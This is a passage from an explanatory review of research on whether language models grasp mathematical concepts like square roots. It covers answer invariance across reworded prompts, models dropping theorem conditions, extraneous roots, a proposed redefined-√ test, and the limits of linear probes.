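Half the answers in each U pair are right, so mean accuracy is R + U/2. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always match, so invariance is R + D. In this report, robust correctness is R.

Two models that are both right 75 per cent of the time can have very different shares:

| | R | D | U | Mean accuracy | Invariance |
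|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Second model | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The first model's answers never depend on the version. A model that always simplifies √(x²) to x would produce these figures if a quarter of the questions had a negative x. The second model answers half of the questions correctly in every version and the other half correctly in only some versions. It would produce the second row on a test with equal numbers of positive and negative x if it computed expressions such as √((−5)²) correctly after "evaluate" but cancelled the square after "simplify". A model that slipped at random on a quarter of all answers would fall between the two, with R about 0.56, D about 0.06 and U about 0.38.

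### The ordering experiments

Jiang and Zhai's main experiments were about people standing in a line. Each prompt listed comparisons between neighbours, such as "James is in front of Andrew", in random order and ended with a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. A second version of each prompt reworded some of the comparisons, so that "James is in front of Andrew" became "Andrew is behind James", and shuffled them again. The two wordings mean the same thing by definition, so the correct answer stayed the same. The lines had between 4 and 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of prompts at each length. Six models had to answer with little or no written reasoning: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, a "mini" version of each, and two sizes of Qwen3.5.

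GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did well on shorter lines. Up to 128 people, both were right at least 94 per cent of the time on the original version. GPT-4.1's results at the two extremes, in per cent, were:

| | 4 people | 1,024 people |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 98.3 | 73.1 |
| Invariance | 97.5 | 67.3 |
| Both right (R) | 97.0 | 56.8 |
| Both wrong (D) | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Exactly one right (U) | 2.5 | 32.7 |

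At 1,024 people, the model answered both versions correctly only slightly more often than the 53 per cent expected if its two answers were independent. The decline looks milder when measured by accuracy alone.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so Jiang and Zhai also sent the original prompts twice. Across all lengths, GPT-4.1's two answers differed 3.6 per cent of the time when the prompts were identical and 12.1 per cent of the time when one was reworded, so most of its inconsistency seems to come from changing the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 35.2 and 42.7 per cent, so most of its inconsistency occurred even with identical prompts. Jiang and Zhai caution that the difference between the two rates does not isolate the effect of wording, because a model may also be less certain of its answer to the reworded prompt.

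A model can also score about the same on both versions while getting different questions right. GPT-5-mini was right 70 per cent of the time on one version and 72 per cent on the other, but in 32.9 per cent of pairs it got only one version right. When the wording changed, 278 of its answers went from right to wrong and 314 went from wrong to right.

High invariance can be just as misleading. With eight people in the line, Qwen3.5-9B gave the same answer to both versions 75 per cent of the time, but it was right only about 57 per cent of the time, not much better than chance. A model that answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time, regardless of the question, will give matching answers in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of pairs. Jiang and Zhai therefore subtract the agreement expected from such a bias. Qwen3.5-9B's corrected score, averaged over all lengths, was zero. When they disabled four small components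 of Qwen3-8B in another experiment, its invariance rose from 81 to 93 per cent while its accuracy fell.

Changing the vocabulary altered the results again. When the same problems used "left" and "right" instead of "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version fell from 93.1 to 70.9 per cent. It answered "yes" to 78 per cent of these prompts, although "yes" was correct for only half. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 81.4 to 86.2 per cent, and it also did well with an invented comparison, "more zorbic than". But no model did well with the invented directions "vorpward" and "morpward", even though the prompt included the rule that each was the reverse of the other.

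These results are limited evidence about reasoning. The person at the front of the line is in front in every comparison that mentions them, so a single sentence is enough to answer the question. A model may therefore succeed without working out the order, or fail with 1,024 people only because it did not find that sentence.

Comparing matched versions also cannot reveal a shortcut that works on both. An earlier form of the test listed the people's names in the order they stood. Jiang and Zhai trained a copy of Qwen3.5-9B on it, and the copy got almost every pair right at every length. When they shuffled the names, its accuracy fell to between 62 and 66 per cent. Its R of nearly 100 per cent had come mostly from reading the order off the list. A test of √ could have the same weakness if every question with a negative x contained a minus sign.

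### What reasoning and training repaired

Letting GPT-5.4 write out its reasoning before answering removed most of the errors. Over lines of up to 1,024 people, its invariance was 79.2 per cent without reasoning, 96.0 per cent with low effort and 99.4 per cent with high effort. At 1,024 people, however, invariance with low effort fell to 78 per cent. In a separate test with 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 with high effort answered 94 per cent of the original versions correctly but only 65 per cent of the reworded ones, although it had room to finish its reasoning. That test also used a different pattern of rewording, so the greater length may not be the cause. GPT-5.4 is no longer one of OpenAI's strongest models, and newer ones may do better.

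If nearly all the errors disappear when the model writes out more steps before answering, a missing concept of "in front of" is a poor explanation for them. The result fits the view that the model has the concept but fails to use it when it must answer immediately. It could also fit the view that the model has several partial procedures, if writing out the steps helps it detect conflicts between them.

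Jiang and Zhai also trained Qwen3.5-9B on other relations to see whether it would improve on "in front of" and "behind". They first used supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to reproduce given answers. The model became perfect on the relations it was trained on, but its invariance on the new relation stayed between 56.6 and 58.3 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent before training. It had apparently learned something about particular words rather than the general idea of an order.

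Reinforcement learning worked better. The method, GRPO, samples several answers to a prompt and strengthens those that earn more than the group's average reward. Average invariance on twelve relations that the model had not trained on rose from 60.0 to 83.5 per cent. On "in front of" and "behind", invariance rose to 73.3 per cent, but with 256 people or more, the two versions agreed less often than the model's bias towards one answer would predict. The reward included a bonus for consistency, but the bonus had no effect because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. The improvement therefore came from rewarding correct answers. The two kinds of training used different data, so the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning is better in general.

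This training also changed the kind of inconsistency. Before training, the model's answers differed 35 per cent of the time between identical prompts and 43 per cent of the time between the two versions. Afterwards, these figures fell to 6 and 27 per cent. Most of the random variation had gone, but much of the dependence on the version remained. The trained model seems to answer less at random and to rely more on procedures that work for some wordings but not others.

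Jiang and Zhai say their method does not locate the cause of a failure: the model could have misread the comparisons or reasoned badly from them. They also looked inside some of the open models. On short lines, Qwen3.5-9B answered "yes" to nearly every question, yet a simple classifier could recover the correct answer from its hidden states almost perfectly. This is consistent with a habit of answering "yes" overriding information the model had, although Jiang and Zhai note that errors could also have arisen earlier in the computation.

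### A proposed test for roots and squares

No one seems to have applied this method to square roots or to the squares of real numbers, so what follows is a proposal. It covers six tasks, whereas Mancoridis and colleagues, in their benchmark, asked for a definition and then tested three uses of it. Every question states that x is real, and the questions about roots also state that √ means the non-negative root.

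| Task | Square root | Square of a real number |
|---|---|---|
| Define | What does √a mean for a ≥ 0? | What does it mean to square a number? |
| Classify | Is √((−5)²) = −5 true? | Can x² equal −9? |
| Compute | Simplify √(x²) for x < 0. | What is (−3)²? |
| Give an example | Find an x for which √(x²) is not x. | Find a negative number whose square is 16. |
| Find an error | −3 = √((−3)²) = √9 = 3 | (−3)² = (−3)(−3) = −9 |
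| Judge its own answer | Is this earlier answer correct? | Is this earlier answer correct? |

Each question about roots should appear in four forms: with the symbol √, with sqrt() as in computer code, in words, and with the exponent ½. The exponent form is useful because a model that cancels the exponents in ((−5)²)^½ gets −5, while one that squares first gets the correct answer, 25^½ = 5. The questions about squares can use (−3)², (-3)^2, "the square of negative three" and (−3)(−3). The examiner should start a new conversation for each prompt, including those that ask the model to judge an earlier answer, and send some prompts twice to measure random variation.

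The test should also include roots inside longer expressions. Kontorovich describes a student, Betty, who gave two opposite answers when a root stood alone but used only one of them when the root was part of a longer calculation. He also asks how anyone who thinks a root has two values could justify √(x²) − √(x²) = 0. For x = 3, such a person should accept 6 and −6 as well as 0.

The next table gives the results each state should produce on questions that require a calculation with a negative x, each asked in two notations. It assumes that a model without the concept answers at random and is right half the time, and that a model with a rule, right or wrong, departs from it on one answer in ten. The last column gives the share of its own wrong answers that the model accepts when shown them again.

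| State | R | D | U | An x for which √(x²) is not x | Own errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concept | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Unpredictable | About half |
| Stable misconception | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.18 | "There is none" | Nearly all |
| Concept with slips | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.18 | A negative number | Very few |
| Different reading, conditions stated | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.18 | A negative number | Very few |
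| Different reading, conditions left out | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.18 | "There is none" | Nearly all |

A stable misconception and occasional slips give the same U, so consistency alone is not enough to distinguish them. They differ in R and D. When the examiner leaves out the conditions, a model with a different reading should change its definition as well as its answers. If the model treats variables as non-negative, it may state that assumption when asked what √(x²) means, whereas a model with a misconception should give √(x²) = x with or without the conditions. The questions about squares need separate scoring, since a model might handle √ badly and still correctly answer that (−3)² = 9. For these questions, the stable misconception is that a negative times a negative is negative. A model with this misconception should answer that no negative number has the square 16, and should not mark (−3)(−3)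 = −9 as an error.

A model with several partial procedures could also have a high U, because the notation would determine which procedure it uses. Unlike a random guesser, it should give the same answer when the examiner repeats a prompt exactly. But a model with no concept could also do that if incidental features of each prompt determined its answer. The examiner can separate the two by checking whether a notation has the same effect on new inputs. If a model answers −5 for ((−5)²)^½ because it cancels the exponents, it should also answer −7 for ((−7)²)^½, −12 for ((−12)²)^½ and x for (x²)^½.

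People should take the same test. Kontorovich has often asked undergraduates, school students and teachers to simplify √(x²), and reports that x and ±x are the most common answers, while |x| is rare. If mathematically trained people also had a high D on the negative questions, the same result in a language model would be evidence of a common human misconception rather than a failure peculiar to machines.

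## Whether models keep a definition's conditions when the setting changes

In the proposed test for roots and squares, every question states that x is real, and the questions about roots add that √ means the non-negative root. A model could pass without knowing why those statements are needed. Mathematicians who use x² ≥ 0 also know when it doesn't hold, and they check the condition when a problem switches from one kind of number to another.

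Any complex number x can be written as a + bi, with a and b real. Its square is a² − b² + 2abi, which is real only if a or b is 0. If b = 0, then x is real and x² = a². If a = 0, then x² = −b², which is negative unless b is also 0. So x² ≥ 0 holds exactly when x is real. But (−x)² = x² holds for every complex x, so someone who learned it only for real x can forget that condition and still apply the rule correctly.

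The product rule for roots, √(ab) = √a·√b, normally requires a and b to be non-negative. In that case √a·√b is a non-negative number whose square is ab, which is what √(ab) means. The rule fails when a = b = −1. In the real numbers, √(−1) is undefined, so the right-hand side is too. In the complex numbers, √(−1) = i, and the rule would give 1 = √1 = √(−1)·√(−1) = i² = −1. The two sides still have the same square, but they can now differ in sign.

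The rule √a·√b = √(ab) is usually stated for nonnegative a and b, but it also holds when only one of them is negative. For example, √(−4)·√9 = 2i·3 = 6i = √(−36). When both are negative, the correct version is √a·√b = −√(ab). A good test would include both cases, because a model that has only memorised a warning about negative numbers would avoid the rule in both, while a model that can work out where the proof fails would avoid it only when both numbers are negative.

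### Restating a theorem in another field

*Objects Without Morphisms* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep track of conditions like these in university mathematics by asking them to restate theorems from one field in the language of a more general or more specific one.

One pair was vector spaces and modules. A vector space is a collection of objects that one can add together and multiply by numbers from a field, a number system that allows division by anything except zero. In a module, the numbers need only form a ring, such as the integers, where division often fails. A vector space is therefore a module over a field, but mathematicians rarely mention the field because the term "vector space" implies it. This standing condition has to be stated once the theorem is about modules. The other pairs were probability and measure theory, with the standing condition that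 the total probability is 1, and set theory and category theory, with the standing condition that the objects are sets.

Every vector space has a basis, meaning a set of elements that combine to give each element of the space in exactly one way. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, restated this as "every module admits a basis", which is false. For example, the numbers 0 and 1 with the rule 1 + 1 = 0 form a module over the integers, but it has no basis because multiplying 1 by 1 or by 3 gives the same element. The model also replaced "vector space" with "module" in a theorem about maps P that satisfy P² = P, and the result was true because that theorem holds for all modules.

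The main results come from 45 theorems, each in a specific and a general version. Seven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, restated each version in the other language, which gave 315 rewrites in each direction. A language model then judged truth, content and scope separately. Content meant agreement with the original about the objects that both versions cover, and scope meant the range of objects covered. The verdicts on scope, in per cent, were:

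| Direction | Same scope | Wider | Narrower | Not comparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to general | 36.5 | 60.6 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| General to specific | 70.7 | 0.3 | 28.3 | 0.6 |

In the general direction, at least 95.6 per cent of the rewrites kept the content, so a check of content alone would have passed almost all of them, including most of those that claimed too much.

The judge found almost no widening in the specific direction, so the researchers tested whether it could recognise widening there. They took 28 of the original statements, deleted the standing condition from each, and mixed them with 28 unaltered rewrites. The judge marked all the altered statements as wider and none of the others. A second judge from a different model family gave the same verdicts on 180 rewrites. An expert who read 60 without seeing the verdicts agreed almost as well (κ = 0.90, where 1 is perfect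 agreement and 0 is chance). The judge's verdicts also largely agreed with a simple text search for the standing condition in rewrites towards the general language. The judge called 2.1 per cent of these rewrites wider when the search found the condition, and 85.9 per cent when it did not.

The 45 theorems also served as a replication. The researchers had reserved them using a rule fixed before reading any statements in the benchmark, and they did their earlier work on another 45. For Claude Opus 5, the difference in widening between the two directions was 82 percentage points on the earlier theorems and 71 on the reserved ones. But in the run with all seven models, Claude Opus 5 widened only 47 per cent of the reserved theorems, so the exact rates are not very stable. The effect was larger on 25 pairs of statements from ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs, where three models widened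 93.3 per cent in the general direction and none in the other.

Swapping nouns would produce this one-sided pattern by itself, since replacing "vector space" with "module" can only widen a claim and the reverse can only narrow it. Some of the narrowing was also probably unavoidable. A theorem about all measures, which include lengths and areas as well as probabilities, covers less when it is restated for probabilities alone. Across the whole benchmark, the text search found the standing condition in 65 of the 90 general statements, so up to 28 per cent of them may have had no faithful specific version. The models narrowed a similar share, 28.3 per cent, though the search misses some phrasings and the match may be partly luck. The widening is better evidence of a problem, because the models could always have avoided it by adding a few words.

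### Missing knowledge or a habit of writing

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a dictionary between fields but not that a theorem's conditions must survive translation. The models may instead be following a convention, since mathematicians routinely leave standing conditions unstated. The paper's abstract seems to support this. It reports that the condition appears in 21.6 per cent of model rewrites and 4.2 per cent of "human statements", which would suggest that people omit it even more often than models do.

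The 4.2 per cent comes from the ProofWiki test, in which models carried the condition across in 3 of 72 rewrites of statements that people had written, so it is not a rate for human writers. The 21.6 per cent is for Claude Opus 5 alone, in 8 of 37 rewrites. It is a lower bound, because the text search missed about half of the conditions that an expert found.

The study gives some evidence of how often people state the condition. Among ProofWiki statements in the specific language, 16.6 per cent of those about vector spaces mention the field, and the figures for probability and set theory are 46.7 and 17.1 per cent. These may be too high, because the search picks up irrelevant matches in ordinary prose. More importantly, they cover only the setting where the condition is redundant, and the study has no human figure for the general setting, where it is needed. The nearest substitute is the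 benchmark's own general statements, which a language model drafted before editing. The condition appears in all 30 about modules, 25 of 30 in category theory and only 10 of 30 in measure theory. A convention of leaving the condition unstated could perhaps explain the models' omissions in measure theory, but it cannot explain those in module theory, and "every module has a basis" is false under any convention.

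The best evidence for a deeper failure comes from an additional experiment with two of the models. Claude Opus 5 mentioned the field in 82.2 per cent of its rewrites about vector spaces, where the term already implies it, and in 4.4 per cent of its rewrites about modules, where it was necessary. It seems to have copied the condition when the original included it and left it out otherwise. People who write about vector spaces mention the field far less often, so convention does not explain this either. Copying does not explain the results for GPT-5.6 Sol between set theory and category theory, where it included the condition in 80.6 per cent of the rewrites that needed it and 13.9 per cent of those that did not.

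Other results suggest that the models do have the relevant knowledge. On the earlier 45 theorems, Claude Opus 5 kept the scope in 6 of the 12 cases where dropping the condition would make the theorem false, but in only 2 of the other 33. This difference would be hard to explain if the model ignored scope entirely, unless it had memorized the correct general versions of some theorems. Of the 37 theorems whose scope it did not keep, 28 would still be true without the condition. The instruction was only to rewrite each theorem "in the language of the target framing", and a mathematician might well consider a true and more general theorem a good answer.

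The researchers also added a sentence to the prompt asking for every hypothesis needed to make the rewrite exactly as strong as the original. With that sentence, Claude Opus 5 included the condition in 33 of 37 rewrites, up from 8. Its new version of the theorem about bases specified a field and also mentioned the axiom of choice, which the proof requires.

Wang and colleagues accept that the model knew the mathematics, but they deny that the instruction gave it proper control. In the specific direction, the number of rewrites with a redundant condition also rose, from 19 to 25 of 37, and the model added conditions to theorems that had no standing condition to carry over. This objection is weaker than it looks because the instruction also told the model to make any implicit setting explicit, so the researchers had asked for many of the redundant conditions.

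Sentences with no mathematical content had mixed effects. Telling Claude Opus 5 that nobody would judge its style reduced the count from 8 to 0, but telling a second model the same thing made no difference. Results also varied between samples. In an earlier run with the same judge throughout, 39 of Claude Opus 5's 45 rewrites passed the scope check in the first sample, 20 in the second and 22 in the third. A model that could not represent the condition should not vary this much.

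Claude Opus 5, at least, appears to know the conditions, but unless asked, it does not seem to check reliably that a restated theorem still covers the same objects. Two further experiments would help confirm this. Researchers could show a model its own rewrite and ask whether it is equivalent to the original, stronger or false. They could also give mathematicians the original prompt, with no extra instruction, and count how often they widen the claim.

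### Conditions in ordinary problem solving

Models also lose conditions when they solve problems, which is a more usual task than restating theorems. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, examined 583 problems from the MATH benchmark that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, had answered incorrectly. They sorted the errors by hand into 21 classes. Errors of conceptual knowledge accounted for only 32 of the problems, or about 5.5 per cent. The model misremembered a theorem or formula in 19 of these and confused two concepts in the other 13.

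The small share of conceptual errors seems to support the view that models have the concepts but fail to use them, though this depends on which errors count as conceptual. In the largest class, with 77 errors, the model applied a theorem without meeting its prerequisites or mishandled its conclusion. Yoshida and colleagues count these as reasoning errors, but if knowing the product rule for roots includes knowing that it fails for two negative numbers, at least some of them are also conceptual errors. Adding the whole class would raise the share to as much as 19 per cent.

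They then wrote a prompt with five questions to consider at each step, including whether the model had verified the prerequisites of the theorems it used. On 4,300 problems, this reduced Llama's average number of wrong answers from 1,111 to 1,079, or about 3 per cent. Qwen3-32B's fell much more, from 692 to 443, but a vaguer reminder to reason validly and read the problem carefully also reduced them to 474. If Llama's main problem had been forgetting to check conditions it understood, one would expect the five questions to help more. But Yoshida and colleagues did not classify the remaining errors, so the prompt may have removed many errors of this kind and introduced others.

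Models have more opportunities in research mathematics to use a theorem where it does not apply. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, audited eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. The proofs addressed three questions from First Proof, a collection of problems from mathematicians' unpublished work. All eight were wrong or incomplete, and each relied on at least one important claim without justifying it.

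In one proof, the model called it "a fundamental result" that two probability measures assign probability zero to the same events. This is false in three dimensions, and the question depended on that point. In four of the eight proofs, the model applied a real theorem or method where its conditions did not hold. One of these expanded the powers of a sum as in school algebra, although the quantities needed additional correction terms. The mistake resembles writing √(−1)·√(−1) = √1, which uses a familiar formula outside the setting where people usually learn it and where it is correct. An automatic search for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" missed all four because nothing in the wording indicated the error.

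The audit does not show how common such errors are. One person carried it out on a tiny sample, and other models had already invented citations or relied on unjustified claims when answering its three questions. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) report results for a much stronger model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. It failed to prove 94 of 245 problems at undergraduate and doctoral level. Unsupported premises and misapplied theorems accounted for 12 of the failures, while in 41 the model misread the problem or chose the wrong approach. The two studies are hard to compare directly because Kong and colleagues apparently put each failure in a single category, so a proof with both a bad strategy and an unsupported premise would count only once. Even so, their results give no reason to think that nearly every failed proof by a strong model contains a misused theorem.

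### Roots that appear from squaring

Equations with square roots test whether a model applies the condition, part of the definition of √, that √ is never negative. To solve √(x + 6) = x, one can square both sides to get x + 6 = x², or (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0, so x is 3 or −2. Only 3 works, because at x = −2 the left side is √4 = 2 and the right side is −2. Squaring introduced −2 as an extraneous root because 2 and −2 have the same square. Anyone who remembers the condition can reject −2 at once, because x has to equal a square root.

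Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, describe a model that accepted −2 early in its training and rejected it later. In their method, one model writes problems and another solves each one several times. The most common answer is treated as correct. When a solution disagrees with that answer, a third model compares it with a solution that agrees and records the cause of the error. The system then generates new problems that invite the same error.

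The first problem in this case was to solve log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. Algebra gives x = 3 ± 2√3, but both logarithms are defined only when x > 5, so the only solution is 3 + 2√3. A version of Qwen3-8B omitted that check in one solution, and the system recorded the cause as a failure to test solutions against the original domain. A later problem was to find the sum of the solutions of √(x + 6) = x. In a response from an earlier round of training, the model added 3 and −2 to get 1. In a response from a later round, it substituted both values into the equation, rejected −2 and answered 3.

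This is a single example, which the researchers chose to illustrate their method. They also report that the solver's agreement with itself on problems of this type rose from 48.2 to 75.0 per cent, but a model can agree with itself on a wrong answer. The training may have taught the model to check its solutions without changing its concept of the square root. To reject −2 in the later response, the model had to evaluate √4 as 2 and not as −2, which it could probably have done from the start.

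*DeepLook* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the equation √(x + 2) − √(x − 3) = 3. Squaring twice gives x = 31/9, but the two square roots are then 7/3 and 2/3, which differ by 5/3, so the equation has no solution. In the example, which the researchers condensed by hand from longer outputs, a majority vote over many attempts still chose 31/9. Voting helps when errors are scattered, but not when most attempts omit the same check.

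The square roots 7/3 and 2/3 add up to 3, so 31/9 would be a solution if the second root sign stood for the negative root. Similarly, −2 solves −√(x + 6) = x. Both extraneous solutions are correct under a different convention for √.

### Changing what √ means

An examiner can therefore test a model's grasp of the convention by changing it. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest launched in 2022 to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, included a task that redefined familiar symbols. One question set π equal to 462 and asked for its first digit. Larger models of the time were more likely to answer 3, the first digit of the usual π, instead of 4, presumably because they had learned the usual value more thoroughly and it was harder to override.

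Those models are long out of date, but Wu and Xiao's experiments suggest that newer ones do not always adopt a special definition either.

Making √ denote the non-positive root, the change already suggested as a test for independent procedures, goes further than the question about π, because it has consequences that a model must work out. The correct answers, worked out here as a proposal and not taken from an experiment, are:

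| Question | Usual meaning | New meaning |
|---|---|---|
| √9 | 3 | −3 |
| √(5²) | 5 | −5 |
| √((−5)²) | 5 | −5 |
| Solve √(x + 6) = x | 3 | −2 |
| √a·√b for positive a and b | √(ab) | −√(ab) |
| Solve x² = 9 | 3 and −3 | 3 and −3 |

The question about √9 only requires changing the sign. The equation is harder, because the model has to keep the root it would normally reject. In the product rule, the two minus signs on the left cancel, so the model has to add one on the right. A model is unlikely to have seen this version in training, so a correct answer would be good evidence that it reasoned from the new definition. A model that gives only −3 for the last question, which has no root sign, is probably putting minus signs everywhere.

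The examiner needs to ask about both √(5²) and √((−5)²), because a model that merely cancels the square will answer −5 to the second, which happens to be correct under the new meaning.

When a model ignores the new definition, the result is harder to interpret than when it follows it. The model may be unable to reason from any unfamiliar definition, or the usual meaning of √ may interfere with the new one. The model may also have treated the redefinition as a mistake and corrected it. Asking what √ means in this conversation would help to identify the last case. To separate the other two, the examiner could give the new definition to an invented symbol, such as ◇. If the model reasons correctly about ◇ but not about the redefined √, it can use a definition it has just read, and the usual meaning of √ is interfering. If it fails with both, that interference is not enough to explain the failure.

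Unfamiliarity can itself cause errors, as it seems to have done with the invented directions in Jiang and Zhai's ordering experiments. The examiner should therefore also test the model with ◇ defined as the ordinary non-negative root. If the model fails even then, it has difficulty with the new symbol, whether or not it also has difficulty with the unusual convention.

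## Whether a definition can be read from a model's internal states

A model that reasons badly about ◇ may not have encoded the definition, or it may have encoded it and then written something inconsistent with it. The two cases can produce the same answers, but the hidden states might differ. Researchers often use a linear probe, a simple classifier, to check what information a hidden state contains. Such a probe recovered correct answers in Jiang and Zhai's ordering experiments.

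### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers that x is negative. The researcher gives it a few thousand short problems, half of them with a negative x, and saves the hidden state at one layer and one position, such as the last word before the answer. Each saved state is a list of numbers h₁, …, hₙ. The researcher labels it 1 if x was negative and 0 if x was positive. Logistic regression then finds weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant b that make

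P(x is negative) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b)))

as close as possible to 1 for the states labelled 1 and to 0 for the others. If the weighted sum, including b, is 0, the probability is 0.5, and if it is 2, the probability is 0.88. To predict a quantity, such as the value of x, linear regression uses the weighted sum itself as the prediction and chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors. The language model stays the same throughout.

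A good fit to these examples means little by itself. Hidden states in Qwen3-14B have 5,120 numbers, and a probe with that many weights can almost always fit 1,000 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. The researcher therefore tests the probe on problems that weren't used to fit it. These should involve new values of x, because otherwise the probe may have learned only that −5 is negative and 7 is positive.

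Repeating the procedure at every layer shows roughly where information becomes available. Yan found in *Addition in Four Movements* that probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct could recover the layout of an addition problem in early layers, the sums of individual digits and signs of carrying in middle layers, and the digits of the result in deeper layers. The best score among 30 or 40 layers will be partly due to luck, so researchers should use a separate set of problems to choose which layer to report.

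A model's hidden states can contain information that a probe fails to find. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes a linear probe that failed at every layer to recover the first digit of a model's answer to sums such as 652 + 185. The model went on to write that digit, so its hidden states must have contained it in some form. It could, for example, have represented the digit as a position on a circle, as in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of addition. A linear probe could miss this because no weighted sum of a circle's two coordinates puts all ten digits in order.

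A probe may also fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a model trained on games of Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When the labels distinguished "my" pieces from "yours", accuracy reached 99 per cent. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about what a model represents linearly is well defined only if it specifies the model, the layer, the property and the data.

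### Detecting a symbol instead of a concept

A probe can also succeed without detecting a representation of the definition. If every example labelled "one value" contains √9 and every example labelled "two values" contains x² = 9, a probe can classify every example correctly just by detecting the root sign. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier can identify the input token very accurately from the earliest layers, so the root sign would be easy to detect.

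Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, give an extreme example. They took deductive, inductive and abductive questions from three benchmarks, one for each type, and a probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy. When they removed everything in the hidden states that was linearly predictable from the question's source, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the probe had detected only the format. But because each type of reasoning came from a single source, removing the source also removed any information about the type. This design therefore cannot show whether the probe detected the format or the type of reasoning, which is a good reason not to use it.

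The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and refit the probe. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) did this with models trained to associate nouns with shapes. Probes picked the right shape out of ten 99.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11.5 per cent after shuffling. But the models stayed at chance when they had to extend the general pattern to new nouns. The probe had found stored pairs, just as a probe for square roots might find only that a model has stored √9 = 3 and √16 = 4.

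*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control for probes that memorise words. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech from 45 tags. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5, so its high score on the real task is weaker evidence about the language model. The equivalent control for roots would randomly assign "one value" or "two values" to each number, so that 9 might always have the first label and 16 the second.

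The control has to test for the likely shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the likely shortcut was a hidden state's position in the model's written reasoning, so one control gave each position a random label.

Researchers can also compare the probe with classifiers that see only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested a probe for the capabilities that a user's request calls for on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probe was right 79 per cent of the time, against about 62 per cent for three text-based classifiers. It evidently used information that these classifiers did not, although a better text-based classifier might have used it too.

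Testing on new wording is another safeguard. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, then tested it on reworded answers to questions not used in the fitting. The probe scored 0.926 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the rewording only added phrases such as "Simply put" to the same answer, which is a smaller change than replacing √9 with "the principal square root of nine".

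### The number-comparison study

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports a large gap between what probes can recover and what models answer. The researchers asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models had no trouble when both numbers were in the same notation, but made many errors when only one was in scientific notation.

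The researchers generated 11,200 of these mixed pairs, using numbers with two to nine digits, and set aside 1,600 for the final test. For each of seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they fitted a logistic probe to the hidden state at the end of the question. The label was 1 if the first number was larger. To measure the models' own answers, they gave each model one worked example followed by the question. They also fine-tuned the models on the same kind of question, in two ways explained below. The accuracy on the test pairs, in per cent, was:

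| Model | Own answer | Probe | Own answer after ordinary fine-tuning | Own answer after fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
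| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

Guessing would get about 50 per cent of the questions right. Two larger OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, got 94.2 and 92.1 per cent right. Outsiders cannot probe these models because their hidden states are not public.

Yuchi and colleagues also fitted linear regressions to predict the size of each number, following a method that *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2025) had used on addition problems. The regressions predicted log₂ of the number, so that the same percentage error counted equally for small and large numbers. For Mistral-7B, the median error was about 2.3 per cent on the generated questions. That is too imprecise to decide between 5.7 × 10² and 580, which differ by less than 2 per cent. When two numbers were within about 15 per cent of each other,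 comparing their predicted sizes was no better than guessing.

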